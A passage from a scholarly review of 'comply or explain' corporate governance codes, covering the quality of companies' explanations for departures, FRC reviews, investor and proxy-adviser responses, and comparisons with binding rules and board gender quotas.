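Greek companies had far more to explain. Nerantzidis (2015), in *Measuring the quality of the "comply or explain" approach*, scored 144 companies listed in Athens on their compliance in 2011 with 52 points of a code written by the Hellenic Federation of Enterprises, a business association. The average company complied on 35 per cent of the points, and companies gave no explanation for 41 per cent of their departures. The sample was not random, so the figures may not hold for all Greek companies. At the average rate of compliance, a company has about 34 departures to explain, and its board may well decide that the code does not really apply to it.

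Swedish companies' explanations look much better. *More than two decades after the Cadbury Report* (Achtenhagen, Inwinkl and colleagues, 2018) examined the 241 companies listed on Nasdaq OMX Stockholm in 2014. About half had departed from the Swedish code, and 71.8 per cent of the explanations were informative when judged in light of that code. The paper concludes that comply-or-explain is effective in Sweden. Its evidence supports this if "effective" means that companies write informative explanations, but reading the explanations can't show whether Swedish boards are better run as a result.

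| Study | Companies and years | No reason, or an inadequate one | General reason | Specific or informative reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arcot and colleagues | UK, 1998–2004 | 17% | about 60% | about 20% |
| Shrives and Brennan | UK, 2004/5 | 25–30% | about 25% | 45% |
| Shrives and Brennan | UK, 2011/12 | 25–30% | about 33% | 40% |
| Hooghiemstra | Netherlands, 2005–2009 | 14% | 47% | 39% |
| Nerantzidis | Greece, 2011 | 41% | not separated | not separated |
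| Achtenhagen and colleagues | Sweden, 2014 | 28%, including general reasons | | 72% |

The British rows show why the table is not a reliable ranking of countries. Arcot and colleagues' sample ended in mid-2004, and Shrives and Brennan's began with the next reporting year. Both studies covered companies from the same index, yet the share of specific explanations is more than twice as high in the later one. Explanations had been improving, but probably not that fast. Arcot and colleagues required details that an outsider could verify, whereas Shrives and Brennan looked for reasons relevant to the company's circumstances, such as directors' names or years of service. Sweden's lead over the Netherlands could similarly come from better explanations or a more lenient test. Comparisons within one study are safer, and neither the Dutch figures nor Shrives and Brennan's show explanations becoming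 more specific over time.

### The Financial Reporting Council's reviews

The FRC has judged explanations more harshly than any of the academics have. Since revising the Code in 2018, it has assessed the quality of reporting each year in a random sample of 100 FTSE 350 and smaller listed companies. In the November 2020 review, which its 2021 guidance on explanations drew on, it found 74 departures and judged only four of the explanations, about 5 per cent, to be of high quality.

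The guidance set out five criteria for a good explanation. A company should:

- name the provision and describe the circumstances that led to the departure
- give a convincing rationale for the alternative it has chosen
- consider the risks of that alternative and describe what it is doing about them
- state when it intends to comply, or that the departure is indefinite
- write in a way that is understandable and persuasive

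The invented specific explanation addresses all five criteria, although a sceptical reader might not be persuaded that an auditor's presence makes up for a missing director. The boilerplate version does not even name the provision. In 2021 the FRC expected companies to address every criterion. In its 2026 update it softened this a little, calling the list "a helpful checklist" and leaving companies to decide how far each point matters.

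Companies gave their worst explanations for departing from Provision 9, under which a chair should be independent when first appointed. Sixteen companies in the 2020 sample disclosed departing from it, and the FRC found none of their reasons satisfactory. One wrote that it had fully explained the matter at the time of the appointment, which does not help readers of the current report. Another said its non-executive directors had determined that the chair "continues to lead the Board effectively". Five years later, the FRC still found explanations of this departure often vague.

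The reviews also count the companies that declared a departure from at least one provision: 64 in the 2021 review, 73 in 2022, 63 in 2023, 28 in 2024 and 25 in 2025. The FRC's *Review of Corporate Governance Reporting* (2024) attributes the sharp fall mainly to Provision 38, which asked companies to bring executives' pension contributions into line with those of their workforce. When the provision was new, many companies were bound by contracts that promised executives more. They moved away from those contracts over the following years, and by 2025 only three companies in the sample still explained a departure from the provision.

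Companies did change their pension contributions after a code recommended it, but how much of the change was due to the duty to explain cannot be determined from annual reports. Some boards may have closed the gap between executive and workforce rates because they were tired of defending it every year. Others would presumably have closed it anyway once an executive left and the contract ended. Separating the two would require a comparison group of companies that faced the same recommendation but did not have to explain, and the reviews have none.

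The FRC's comments on the quality of explanations changed little for several years. According to FM magazine's *UK FRC*, the 2023 review noted unexplained departures and boilerplate that failed to convince readers a departure benefited the company. In 2024 the FRC found that some companies explained one departure but not another, and that some reported correcting a departure without saying why it had happened. Some justified keeping a chair past nine years by citing the chair's experience and knowledge, but the FRC objected that readers would expect both of any board member. Companies had told the FRC that they feared votes against them if they explained a departure, which might account for some of the vagueness.

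The FRC (2025) was more positive when it announced its next review, saying that companies were increasingly giving clear and specific explanations. In the review itself, however, it found that some explanations were still narrow and unclear. It printed two companies' explanations for not having an external review of the board's performance. In the weak one, the company wrote that an anonymous internal questionnaire was enough for honest feedback. In the stronger one, the company explained that so many directors had changed over three years that an outside evaluation would have been of limited benefit, described what it had done instead, and committed the board to reconsidering the method in 2025.

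### The rise in departures in 2026

The November 2026 review was the first to cover reports under the 2024 Code, and the number of companies declaring a departure rose from 25 to 39. The FRC described the rise as companies "making active use" of the Code's flexibility, but judged the quality of their explanations inconsistent and still in need of improvement. It did not give a cause for the rise in its announcement. Chance is an unlikely explanation, since two random samples of 100 from the same population would differ by 14 or more only about four times in 100.

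New provisions probably do not explain much of the rise either. The most common departures concerned chair independence, chair tenure and the annual review of the board's performance. None of these subjects was new, and companies in the 2025 sample had departed from provisions on all three. Provision 29, the demanding new provision on internal controls, did not yet apply to the reports. The mix of companies changes each year and may have contributed, because smaller companies departed slightly more often than larger ones, but that difference is too small to account for a rise of 14 companies.

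More companies may have departed from the Code, or the same number may have departed and more of them admitted it. The regulator had been encouraging candour for years, and the updated guidance it published in March 2026 describes an explanation as better evidence of good governance than box-ticking. The guidance came rather late to be the main cause, since companies with a December year-end would have been finishing their annual reports by then. The announcement doesn't count the departures that companies left undeclared each year, so it can't show whether candour rose.

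### Claims of compliance that are not true

Most academic studies cover only the departures that companies admitted. Shrives and Brennan excluded every company that claimed full compliance, and Seidl and colleagues did not look for undeclared departures. A company that wrongly claims to comply is therefore not graded. The shares of poor explanations are high even though the studies leave out the companies whose reporting was worst.

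The evidence that some companies depart from the code without saying so comes mainly from the regulator, which compares companies' claims with the rest of their annual reports. In the sample behind its 2021 guidance, the FRC found several companies that had not acknowledged a departure, including some that claimed full compliance. Besides the long-serving chairs described earlier, it found companies without the policy Provision 36 requires on how long directors must hold shares after leaving. Some of these companies wrote that they would consider this when they next revised their pay policy, but did not declare a departure. Other companies had not consulted their workforce about executive pay but still claimed to comply with a provision under which they should describe that consultation.

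Some of these companies had probably misread the Code. Provision 41, for instance, has seven elements, and a company that reports on only six has departed from it, perhaps without noticing. Misreading is a less likely explanation for departures on chair tenure, where the board only has to count the years. Shrives and Brennan noticed a less clear case, in which companies that had departed during the year but complied by its end often gave no explanation, although the Code applies to the whole year.

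The FRC reported in 2024 that only a small number of companies had failed to disclose a departure, far fewer than the year before. The undeclared departures concerned chair tenure and pensions. In its 2026 guidance the FRC again mentioned "several" companies that reported full compliance despite a clear departure, and warned that this can lead readers to doubt the rest of the annual report. Neither "a small number" nor "several" is a rate, and the regulator can only detect departures that are evident from the annual report. A reader can work out a chair's tenure from the date the chair joined the board, but nobody outside the company can easily tell whether the directors really discussed the workforce's views on pay.

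Auditors are better placed to check, but in the years that Shrives and Brennan studied, they had to review only nine provisions, and only to see whether the company had disclosed any departure from them. They did not have to assess the reasons. No auditor in either period raised a concern, but this is weak evidence against them, because the companies in the sample had all declared departures and an auditor needed to speak up only if a disclosure was inadequate. It is more revealing that in 2004/5 the auditors of six companies reported reviewing seven provisions, the number under the previous version of the code, so some of them were probably repeating old wording.

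## How investors respond to departures

Regulators mostly leave investors to judge a company's reasons for departing from a code, and auditors do not assess those reasons. Investors can respond by selling the shares, voting against directors or pressing the board in private. Researchers have mostly studied share prices and profits, with much less work on votes. Some have asked investors and companies for their views.

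Investors who read companies' explanations would accept well-justified departures and object to poorly justified ones. Investors who merely count departures would object to both. Investors who look at returns would tolerate both while the shares do well and object when they fall. Comply-or-explain works as intended only if enough investors read the explanations.

### Tolerance for companies that perform well

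In 2006 Iain MacNeil and Xiao Li studied British companies with an established record of departing from the code, and considered why the market allowed it. *Firm Performance and Comply or Explain Disclosure in Corporate Governance* (Rose, 2016) reports their main finding, that investors' tolerance of departures appeared to depend partly on the company's share performance. If investors were weighing the reasons for a departure, share performance should not have changed how convincing they found the same explanation.

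MacNeil and Li's choice of companies may have shaped the result, because a company whose shares fell might have given in to pressure and complied before building up a long record of departures. But if investors were judging companies by returns, one would expect them to apply pressure when returns fell.

The financial crisis provides some evidence of such pressure. Hawas and Tse studied 139 FTSE 350 companies from 2005 to 2009 and found that patterns of compliance changed during the crisis. They concluded that companies complied to raise money more cheaply and win back shareholders' trust. Their study is one of 24 reviewed in Ali's doctoral thesis, *Real Effects of the German Corporate Governance Code* (2024).

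Sridhar Arcot and Valentina Bruno gave a more favourable account of departures in their 2007 working paper *One Size Does Not Fit All, After All*. They reported that British companies that departed from the code for genuine reasons outperformed all others, including those that complied in full, as supporters of flexibility would hope.

The pattern could also arise because successful companies are freer to depart, even if departing does nothing for performance. Suppose that 50 of 100 companies are profitable and that departing from the code has no effect on profits. Shareholders leave the profitable companies alone, and 30 of them depart. Shareholders press the unprofitable companies harder, and only 10 of those depart. Of the 40 companies that depart, 30 (75 per cent) are profitable, compared with 20 of the 60 that comply (33 per cent). A researcher comparing the two groups would find the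 departing companies more than twice as likely to be profitable.

Economists call this reverse causation, and it can also make compliance look valuable. Successful companies can afford the lawyers and committees that compliance requires, and they may have less to hide. Andres and Theissen, whose work Rose describes, studied a German recommendation to publish each executive's pay. Companies with higher market values relative to their assets were more likely to follow it, and companies that paid their executives more were less likely to. A correlation between compliance and performance, whether positive or negative, is therefore weak evidence about what investors reward.

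Researchers can reduce the problem by comparing compliance in one year with performance in later years. They can also use an instrument, a factor that affects whether a company complies but has no other connection with its performance. Rose points out that good instruments are hard to find when performance is the outcome. Almost anything that changes how a company is governed, such as its size or who owns it, could also affect its performance.

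### An explained departure as a strength

Most researchers who score companies against a code give a point for following a provision and nothing for departing from it. This assumes that the code is always right. Luo and Salterio tried a different scale on about 650 listed Canadian companies in 2006. For each of 47 recommended practices, a company scored one point if it followed the recommendation, two if it explained an alternative that achieved the same aim, and none if it did neither.

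A company that followed all 47 recommendations would score 47. One that followed 42 and explained good alternatives to the other five would score 52, while one that followed 42 and explained nothing would score 42. The usual scoring would give the last two companies 42 points each.

Luo and Salterio compared the scores with Tobin's Q, which is roughly a company's market value divided by the book value of its assets. A high Tobin's Q means that investors value the company at more than its assets cost. Companies with higher scores had clearly higher Tobin's Q and slightly higher returns on equity, meaning profit as a percentage of shareholders' money. These links weakened or disappeared under the usual scoring. The relationship between governance and value therefore depended on the explained alternatives, which the usual scoring leaves out.

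Fewer than 7 per cent of the companies followed every recommendation, and about 45 per cent followed between 42 and 46. Luo and Salterio doubted that so many would risk bad publicity by stopping just short of full compliance unless the last few recommendations were expensive for them. Canadian companies most often departed from the recommendations about independence, which required directors from a small pool of qualified people.

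This is the best evidence that investors value a well-explained departure, but it comes from a single year. Well-run companies may both earn high valuations and write good explanations. Investors may also have been responding to the alternative arrangement itself, which they could have learned about in meetings with the board rather than from the explanation. The Canadian press ranked companies by how many recommended practices they adopted, so investors who wanted a simple count could easily have found one.

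For the 2010 financial year, Rose scored 155 companies listed in Copenhagen on 71 recommendations. A company earned a point for following a recommendation or for explaining a departure reasonably. It earned nothing for a poor explanation or for claiming to comply when it did not. The median company scored 66.

The difference between a reasonable and a poor explanation was sometimes small. The Danish code recommended a retirement age for directors, and S.P. Group explained that age limits discriminate and that a director's contribution matters more than age. Rose accepted this explanation but gave no point to Brd. Klee, which wrote that it had decided to have no age limit. S.P. Group gave a real argument, but it would apply to any company, so the British researchers who looked for company-specific details would probably have called it general.

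Each additional point on a company's governance reporting score was associated with a return on equity 1.3 percentage points higher. If better reporting caused this, a ten-point improvement would raise return on equity by 13 percentage points, which is hard to believe. It is more plausible that at least much of the link exists because successful companies produce better reports, and Rose accepts that causation could run that way. Rose also could not account for family and other large shareholders, because Danish rules did not require companies to publish exact holdings.

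The results differed across the parts of the score. Companies with better scores on executive pay had higher returns on equity but not on assets. Those with better scores on board composition had higher returns on assets but not on equity. Scores on risk management were not linked to either measure. If good reporting on pay reflected better management, companies with better pay scores should probably have had higher returns on both measures.

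Rose's results also provide little evidence about investors, because return on equity and return on assets come from a company's accounts, which can show high profits whether or not anybody reads its explanations. Rose used accounting measures because shares in many small Danish companies trade too rarely for market measures to be reliable. About as many zero marks came from false claims of compliance as from poor explanations, so a low score could also mean that a company was generally careless about its reporting.

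### German share prices

Researchers have studied share price reactions most often in Germany, where companies have declared their departures every year since 2002. Companies did not have to give reasons until 2009, so most of the German studies could only test whether investors responded to the number of departures.

In an early study, Drobetz and colleagues sent a questionnaire to 253 companies and rated the governance of the 91 that replied out of 30. Companies with higher ratings had higher market values, and a portfolio of highly rated companies outperformed one of poorly rated companies between January 1998 and March 2002. But the code appeared only in February 2002, so almost all of those returns came before any company could have followed it. Investors may have been rewarding good governance that already existed, or companies that had done well may have found it easier to score highly.

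Goncharov and colleagues found that large companies with fewer departures had higher share prices in 2002 and 2003, after allowing for their earnings. They tried to deal with reverse causation by using instruments such as board size, ownership and debt, and the result held. These instruments are doubtful, though, because a company's debts and owners can affect its share price directly.

Mahr and colleagues used an event study, which is less exposed to the problem. In an event study, researchers compare how a share price moves around an announcement with how it would normally have moved. The company's past success is already in the price before the announcement, so any unusual movement should reflect the news. Mahr and colleagues compared companies that declared two departures or fewer with those that declared six or more. They found no effect on share prices, and no long-run effect from later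 changes in the level of compliance.

If a company's share price does not move when it declares a departure, investors may not care about the departure, or they may already have known about it, since shareholders can see who chairs a company long before its board declares a departure. In an event study in Spain, Fernandez-Rodriguez and colleagues found that shares rose when a company announced that it would comply with the code and substantially restructure its board, while other announcements of compliance had no effect. They measured price movements over 20 days on either side of each announcement, so unrelated news could have affected the results, but the contrast suggests that investors respond more to changes in who runs a company than to statements about a code.

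Kaspereit and colleagues found that investors rewarded compliance over a longer period. They estimated the cost of equity, which is the annual return that investors require for holding a company's shares. Following one more recommendation out of about 80 reduced it by roughly 0.17 percentage points. At that rate, the 4.4 departures that the average large German company declared in 2006 would have raised its cost of equity by about 0.75 percentage points. This is a lot of money for a large company, and many of the recommendations were cheap to follow. Either boards did not know what their departures were costing them, or the estimate partly reflects other differences between companies that comply and companies that do not.

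Bassen and colleagues and Stiglbauer each studied 100 companies and found no reward for compliance. The table lists these results with a later one by Ali, who graded the explanations themselves.

| Study | German companies and years | What the researchers measured | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drobetz and colleagues | 91 companies, returns for 1998–2002 | Governance rating | Higher value for higher ratings |
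| Goncharov and colleagues | 61 companies, 2002–2003 | Number of departures | Higher share prices with fewer departures |
| Mahr and colleagues | 315 companies, from 2002 | Number of departures | No effect on share prices |
| Bassen and colleagues | 100 companies, 2005 | Compliance with the code | Lower Tobin's Q with more compliance, no link with profits |
| Stiglbauer | 100 companies, 2007 | Governance score | No link with market value or shareholder returns |
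| Kaspereit and colleagues | Listed companies, 2003–2012 | Share of recommendations followed | Lower cost of equity with more compliance |
| Ali | 106 companies, 2015–2018 | Quality of explanations | No link with Tobin's Q |

Studies of the same code in the same country therefore reach different conclusions about whether investors reward compliance, ignore it or penalise it. The sample of 61 companies is small, several studies cover a single year, and nearly every team built its own measure of compliance. The event study, whose design best separates the effect of a declaration from that of past success, found no effect from declarations.

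### Whether good explanations earn a better price

Ali graded 2,857 explanations from one to five, giving one for no explanation, two for boilerplate and five for a reason specific to the company. Companies that complied in full also received a five. Each company's score was the average grade of its explanations, regardless of how many departures it had. A company with 20 departures, all specifically explained, would therefore score five, compared with two for a company with one departure and a boilerplate explanation. The score is thus a fairly direct way to test whether investors read the reasons companies give.

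Companies whose explanations scored better did not have higher values of Tobin's Q. The estimate for the whole sample was slightly negative, and a gap that large would arise by chance 28 per cent of the time if there were no link. Ali also tested large and small companies separately and found no clear link in either group. Return on equity was about two percentage points lower for each extra point of the score, but this link disappeared when Ali used a simpler grading scale.

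Ali also counted how many explanations of each type a company gave. Among large companies, each additional boilerplate explanation was associated with a Tobin's Q about 0.09 lower, and each additional specific explanation with one about 0.10 lower. The average for large companies was 1.6, so each additional explanation of either type was associated with a valuation about 6 per cent lower. If investors had been reading the reasons, specific explanations should have lowered a company's valuation less than boilerplate ones.

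Ali suggests that a detailed explanation may draw investors' attention to a problem. Companies in trouble may also have more to explain, because their directors resign and their plans change. The result is not very strong. Ali estimated 30 links between explanations and performance, across different types of explanation, sizes of company and measures of performance. Three were statistically significant at the 5 per cent level, and chance alone would produce one or two. All three were negative, so none of the 30 gave reliable evidence that a good explanation helped.

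The results were better for some chapters of the German code. Large companies with higher scores on transparency had a higher Tobin's Q, as did companies with higher scores on financial reporting and auditing. But the transparency test used 70 annual observations, and companies gave only 27 explanations on transparency across all four years. At least 43 observations therefore contained no explanation on transparency, and presumably received the top grade, which Ali gave for full compliance. The higher valuations may reflect compliance rather than explanations.

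Ali reports that Ullah and colleagues graded British and German explanations on a similar scale and found that better explanations went with better performance in Britain but not in Germany. British shareholders are more dispersed, so they may depend more on what a company publishes. In Germany, outside investors may see little point in judging an explanation if they cannot outvote a controlling family. Either account would fit both results, though neither result rules out reverse causation.

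### Votes and proxy advisers

Shareholders can object to a departure most directly by voting against the directors responsible for it. These votes are hard to interpret because shareholders vote on whether to re-elect a director, not on the explanation. When 15 per cent of votes go against a chair who has stayed past nine years, some shareholders may object to the chair's tenure, some to the share price and some to a failed takeover. There is also much less evidence on votes than on share prices.

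A researcher could separate these motives by comparing votes on the same person before and after a departure began. Softcat's annual votes on Graeme Watt will allow this once he passes the nine-year limit. If support fell sharply at the next vote while the company's results were unchanged, that would suggest shareholders cared about the limit itself. If support fell at companies with boilerplate explanations but not at those with specific ones, that would suggest shareholders had read the explanations.

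Even a comparison like that would miss much of what happens in private. A board that consults shareholders first, as Softcat's did, will often drop its plan if they strongly oppose it, and the plan never reaches a vote. Departures put to a vote are disproportionately ones that large shareholders have already accepted, so high support for them does not mean that investors accept departures in general.

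Many institutional investors also rely on proxy advisers, firms that analyse the items on a company's ballot and recommend how to vote. These investors may hold shares in thousands of companies, most of which hold annual meetings within a few months of each other. Most of these investors have far smaller governance teams than BlackRock. An adviser publishes a general voting policy, applies it to each company and sends its clients a report. If the policy limits a chair's tenure, a company's explanation for exceeding the limit matters only if the adviser's analyst can make an exception and does so.

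An invented example shows how much could depend on that analyst. Suppose investors with 25 per cent of the votes always follow one adviser, and 5 per cent of the remaining votes always go against the chair. About 4 per cent of all votes go against the chair if the adviser recommends re-election, and about 29 per cent if it recommends opposition. The chair keeps the job in both cases. But opposition above 20 per cent triggers the duty under Provision 4 of the UK Code to consult shareholders and report back, so the adviser's recommendation decides whether the board has to answer publicly for its departure.

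Lu's essay *The Value of the "Comply or Explain" Principle* (2021) argues that commercial agencies tick boxes and that institutional investors rely on them too much. For the claim about box-ticking, Lu cites a paper by Renders and colleagues on governance ratings, which are scores that investors can buy. Rose describes the ratings in that paper, from a firm called Deminor, as covering more than 300 criteria. Such a rating will tend to reward compliance and leave little room for reasons. But ratings are different from voting recommendations, and the paper by Renders and colleagues does not establish how advisers treat explanations when they recommend a vote.

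The FRC's guidance of March 2026 asks shareholders and proxy advisers not to favour strict compliance over effective governance. It encourages them to treat departures positively in their voting policies and leave room to consider each company's alternative and explanation. Investors and advisers can ignore this advice without having to say so. Some also report under the voluntary UK Stewardship Code, which covers how investors look after their clients' money. The 2026 edition applies to proxy advisers as well as pension schemes and fund managers, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Davis Polk Discusses Key Developments in UK Corporate Governance Last Year* (2026). Firms that judge explanations can therefore choose whether to report on how they do it, although the companies that write the explanations have a legal duty to report.

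In companies with a controlling shareholder, other shareholders' votes can do little. About 16 per cent of the Danish companies that Rose studied did not follow the recommendation that at least half the board be independent. Most explained their reasons quite well, and a common reason was that a single shareholder had enough votes to choose the directors. This explanation is honest and specific, and from it other shareholders can also see that voting against the directors would not remove them.

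According to Rose, the Copenhagen exchange also informally contacted companies with very low compliance and encouraged them to comply more, but had not imposed any official sanctions. Because the exchange approached companies based on how many departures they had, it gave those companies more reason to comply than to improve their explanations.

### What investors and companies say

In 2009 RiskMetrics, a consultancy that then owned a large proxy adviser, led a study of governance codes for the European Commission. Regulators, listed companies and institutional investors overwhelmingly supported comply-or-explain. Most also thought it was not working properly, and only about a quarter of respondents thought companies' governance disclosures, particularly their explanations, were good enough.

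These answers are consistent, because a respondent can like a principle and dislike how companies apply it. Respondents may have supported the principle partly because the alternative was more legislation. Companies had an interest in avoiding that, and investors who were content to judge for themselves had no reason to ask for it. The dissatisfaction is more informative, since investors who never looked at explanations would have little basis for calling them poor. But some respondents may have been repeating a common opinion, and a survey cannot show how often investors act on explanations they find poor.

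Mahr and colleagues asked foreign institutional investors to judge actual explanations from German companies. The investors sorted them into personal matters, requirements of the company or its industry, and reasonably explained decisions. They considered only a fraction of the explanations reasonable and unavoidable, and gave no weight to personal matters. The investors could evidently tell explanations apart when asked, but the same research found no effect of departures on share prices, so these judgements do not seem to have influenced their trading much.

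Companies think investors are less discriminating than this, which is why they told the FRC that they feared hostile votes and why David Mayhew complained about the stigma of explaining. Other writers have since treated Mayhew's complaint as an established fact. Lu writes that empirical studies have shown that many investors ignore explanations and treat every departure as a failure, but cites Mayhew's essay for the claim, which gives one banker's views.

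The regulator now says much the same. The FRC acknowledged the suspicion of departures in March, and it now blames that suspicion for both boilerplate and unnecessary compliance (FRC, 2026). Its chief executive, Richard Moriarty, wrote that a well-reasoned explanation "is not a red flag". *Corporate Reporting* (Flockhart, 2026), a law firm's summary of the guidance, mentions earlier concerns that some investors preferred full compliance to arrangements designed for the company.

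If the FRC is right, investors' counting of departures and companies' poor explanations reinforce each other. Companies that expect investors to count departures declare as few as they can and write little about those they do declare. Investors then find nothing worth reading in the annual report, so they can judge a company only by its number of departures. A board that writes a careful explanation gains little from it, because few investors are still looking for one.

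The FRC gave no figures for how widespread the suspicion is, and it has an interest in defending the flexibility of its own Code. Luo and Salterio's Canadian results support its claim that an explanation is better evidence of good governance than box-ticking, but Ali's German results do not. The FRC's November review found a jump in declared departures, which might mean the fear is fading.

Several of the price studies found no penalty for departing from a code, which is hard to reconcile with companies' fear of explaining. Boards may overestimate the danger, or the penalty may fall on directors personally. A chair who receives a 29 per cent vote against re-election has been publicly embarrassed and may find it harder to get another appointment, even if the share price has not moved. Directors deciding whether to depart from a code will consider their own re-election as well as the company's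 value, so a survey of directors could find strong pressure to comply where a study of share prices finds none.

### Reasons, counts or returns

The studies give the least support to the idea that investors routinely read the reasons companies give for departures. German companies with better explanations did not have higher valuations, and among large companies, those that gave specific explanations had valuations as low as those that used boilerplate. Investors could distinguish good reasons from bad ones in a questionnaire, but there is little evidence that they did so when setting prices. The Canadian result is the main exception, and the British results on companies that explain well are consistent with it. All of these results could arise because good companies explain themselves well and would have had high valuations anyway.

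The evidence on whether investors count departures is mixed. Surveys and companies' own accounts suggest they do, and so do the German studies that found lower share prices or a higher cost of equity for companies with more departures. The event study found no reaction, and two other German studies found that compliance brought no reward. The number of departures probably matters more to proxy advisers, rating firms and exchanges, which have to apply one standard to many companies, than to fund managers who know a company well. There are no good voting data to confirm this.

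MacNeil and Li's suggestion that investors look at returns would explain two results that the other two ideas do not. Some companies departed for years without consequences, and some became keener to comply during the financial crisis. The suggestion is also the most worrying for accountability, because shareholders would question a board's departures only after the company had begun to do badly. A code is meant to prompt those questions earlier, when the answers can still make a difference.

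The three ways of judging can operate together. An investor covering hundreds of companies might ignore most departures, use the number of departures to choose which companies to examine, and read the explanations only at companies whose shares have performed poorly. Average valuations would then hardly respond to the quality of explanations, even though a few boards each year would face detailed questions about theirs. A well-written explanation would help those companies, but their directors could not know in advance which year they would need it.

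## How comply-or-explain compares with binding rules

A government that wants more independent directors can require them by law or recommend them in a code. Poor explanations and inattentive investors would matter less if companies changed their boards as much under a code as under a law. Researchers usually test whether they do by comparing countries, because a country seldom applies both regimes to similar companies at the same time.

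### Board reforms in 41 countries

In *Board reforms and firm value*, Fauver, Hung and colleagues (2017) concluded that board reforms raised company value, and that comply-or-explain reforms raised it more than binding ones.

*Board Reforms and Firm Value* (Fauver, Hung and colleagues, 2015), the working paper behind the article, covers 32,656 companies and one major reform in each of 41 countries between 1990 and 2012. In 22 countries the reform was a comply-or-explain code, such as the UK's 1998 Combined Code. In the other 19 it was a law or regulation, such as the US Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which requires listed companies to have independent audit committees.

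The method, called difference-in-differences, compares changes rather than levels. Suppose the average Tobin's Q in one country rises from 1.5 to 1.8 around the time of its reform, while it rises from 1.5 to 1.7 in countries that have not reformed. A researcher would credit the reform with the extra 0.1, assuming that the two groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount. Fauver and colleagues tested that assumption by pretending that each reform had happened five years earlier or later than it did. They found no effect at these false dates, which supports the assumption.

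Tobin's Q rose by 0.065 after the real reforms, or 3.9 per cent of the average of 1.65. It rose by 0.097 after comply-or-explain reforms and by 0.060 after binding ones. The working paper concluded that the benefit was concentrated among comply-or-explain reforms because only their estimate was statistically significant. But the difference between the two estimates is 0.037, with a standard error of about 0.077 (calculated from the published figures), so it could easily be due to chance.

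The working paper also split the countries by the strength of their rule of law, and the gap between the two regimes depended heavily on it.

| Change in Tobin's Q after the reform | Comply-or-explain | Binding |
|---|---|---|
| Countries with a stronger rule of law | +0.072 | −0.120 |
| Countries with a weaker rule of law | +0.155 | +0.137 |

In countries with weaker rule of law, companies gained almost as much from binding reforms as from codes. The advantage of comply-or-explain came from countries with stronger rule of law, where binding reforms seemed to reduce value, though that estimate was not statistically significant either. American companies supplied 38 per cent of the observations for binding reforms, and Sarbanes-Oxley also imposed expensive duties on internal controls and audits. The negative estimate may therefore reflect the cost of that law more than the effect of binding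 rules in general.

A country's regime isn't always obvious. Fauver and colleagues counted Canada's 2004 reform as binding, but Luo and Salterio treated Canada as a comply-or-explain country and found that investors there valued explained departures. Fauver and colleagues report that counting Canada as comply-or-explain instead did not affect their results.

Some results changed between the working paper and the 2017 article. In the working paper, reforms that separated the roles of chair and chief executive raised firm value. In the article they did not, and the gains came from reforms to the independence of boards and audit committees.

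The method can also give wrong estimates when countries reform in different years, because it uses countries that have already reformed as comparisons for those that reform later. Suppose a reform adds 0.10 to Tobin's Q at once and the gain then fades by 0.02 a year. Country A reforms in 2001 and country B in 2005. Between 2004 and 2005, B gains 0.10 and A loses 0.02, so a researcher comparing them would estimate the effect of B's reform at 0.12 instead of 0.10. If the effect changes over time in other ways, the estimate can miss a real effect or have the wrong sign.

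Baker, Larcker and Wang reanalysed the reforms with methods that correct for this problem, and most of the original results were no longer statistically significant. Fauver, Li and colleagues replied to this criticism in *Re-Examining Board Reforms and Firm Value* (2021). If it is uncertain that board reforms raised value at all, the smaller difference between two kinds of reform is even more uncertain.

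Countries also choose their regimes, perhaps for reasons connected with the outcome. According to a summary by HKUST (2018), the Hong Kong university where two of the researchers worked, comply-or-explain reforms generally occur where reform is more necessary. If so, companies in those countries had more room to improve and might have gained as much or more from a law. The claim is a little puzzling, since Sweden, Switzerland and Norway chose codes while Egypt, Colombia and Indonesia chose binding rules. Perhaps "necessary" means something narrow, such as having boards with few independent directors.

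### Value to shareholders and effects on everyone else

Tobin's Q measures only value to investors, so a reform that made companies safer for their neighbours but slightly less profitable would count as a failure in this research. Even if only investors' interests matter, which regime works better depends on the purpose of the reform.

In *Reforms Protecting Minority Shareholders and Firm Performance* (2021), researchers at the University of Groningen studied 65 countries from 2005 to 2018. Reforms that protected minority shareholders raised the value of companies more under binding rules than under comply-or-explain, the opposite of the result for board reforms. A plausible reason is that a controlling shareholder who profits at the expense of the others can depart from a comply-or-explain rule and just give an explanation, because the others don't have the votes to object.

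The research most relevant to people outside the company also favours binding rules. *Corporate Governance Reforms Around the World*, which also uses difference-in-differences, found that companies' environmental and social performance improved after governance reforms, and tended to improve more in countries with binding reforms than in those with comply-or-explain. Shareholders enforce comply-or-explain codes, and they have less reason to press for changes that mainly benefit other people. But the improvement was also larger at companies with more institutional investors, so some shareholders may have pressed for such changes.

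Ratings of social performance usually depend partly on what companies publish, so a company under a strict legal regime may score higher by publishing more without behaving better. The reforms concerned boards, not pollution or working conditions, so any effect on outsiders was indirect. No equally broad comparison measures accidents, injuries or other harm directly.

### Comply-or-explain in statute and outside it

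Countries differ in whether they put the comply-or-explain duty in statute. Germany and the Netherlands did so first, Belgium followed in 2010, and the UK relies on the Listing Rules. Annika Galle, a Dutch legal scholar, compared companies in these four countries and Italy. She found more compliance with the codes where the comply-or-explain principle rested on non-statutory norms than where it rested on statute.

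One possible explanation for Galle's result is that companies follow a code more willingly when they feel it is their own. Business bodies helped set up the Cadbury committee, and boards may resent a parliament's interference more than their peers' advice. But the five countries differed only in the legal basis of the duty to report, and none forced companies to follow the code, so the result is not evidence against mandates.

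The German companies that Seidl and colleagues studied declared more than four times as many departures from their code as the British companies did from theirs. But the German code was longer, with around 80 recommendations against 48 provisions in the British one, and after adjusting for length the gap is less than threefold. The British code was also a decade older, so companies had had more time to adapt to it.

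A statute may also make companies more honest about their departures. In 2009 Germany's Federal Court of Justice ruled that shareholders could challenge the annual vote approving the directors' conduct if the company's declaration about its compliance with the governance code was materially wrong. Falsely claiming full compliance therefore carried a legal risk. Researchers who count declared departures would record a false claim as compliance, so a regime that punishes false claims can appear to have lower compliance.

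Legislators may also have acted because companies were ignoring a code. The Dutch government gave the 2003 code a statutory basis after companies had largely failed to act on the voluntary recommendations of 1997, on which it had relied until then. In such cases, low compliance causes the statute rather than the other way round.

### Quotas and targets for women on boards

Rules on women directors allow a cleaner comparison because the outcome is easy to count and doesn't depend on share prices. Some countries set a legal quota with a penalty for missing it. Others set a target and asked companies to report their progress or explain why they had fallen short.

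Norway's parliament passed a 40 per cent gender quota for company boards in 2003 but gave companies until mid-2005 to reach it voluntarily. Too few did, so the quota became binding in 2006, with a two-year transition after which a court could dissolve a company that still did not comply. Kenneth Ahern and Amy Dittmar, in *The Changing of the Boards*, calculated that an average board had to replace about 30 per cent of its members.

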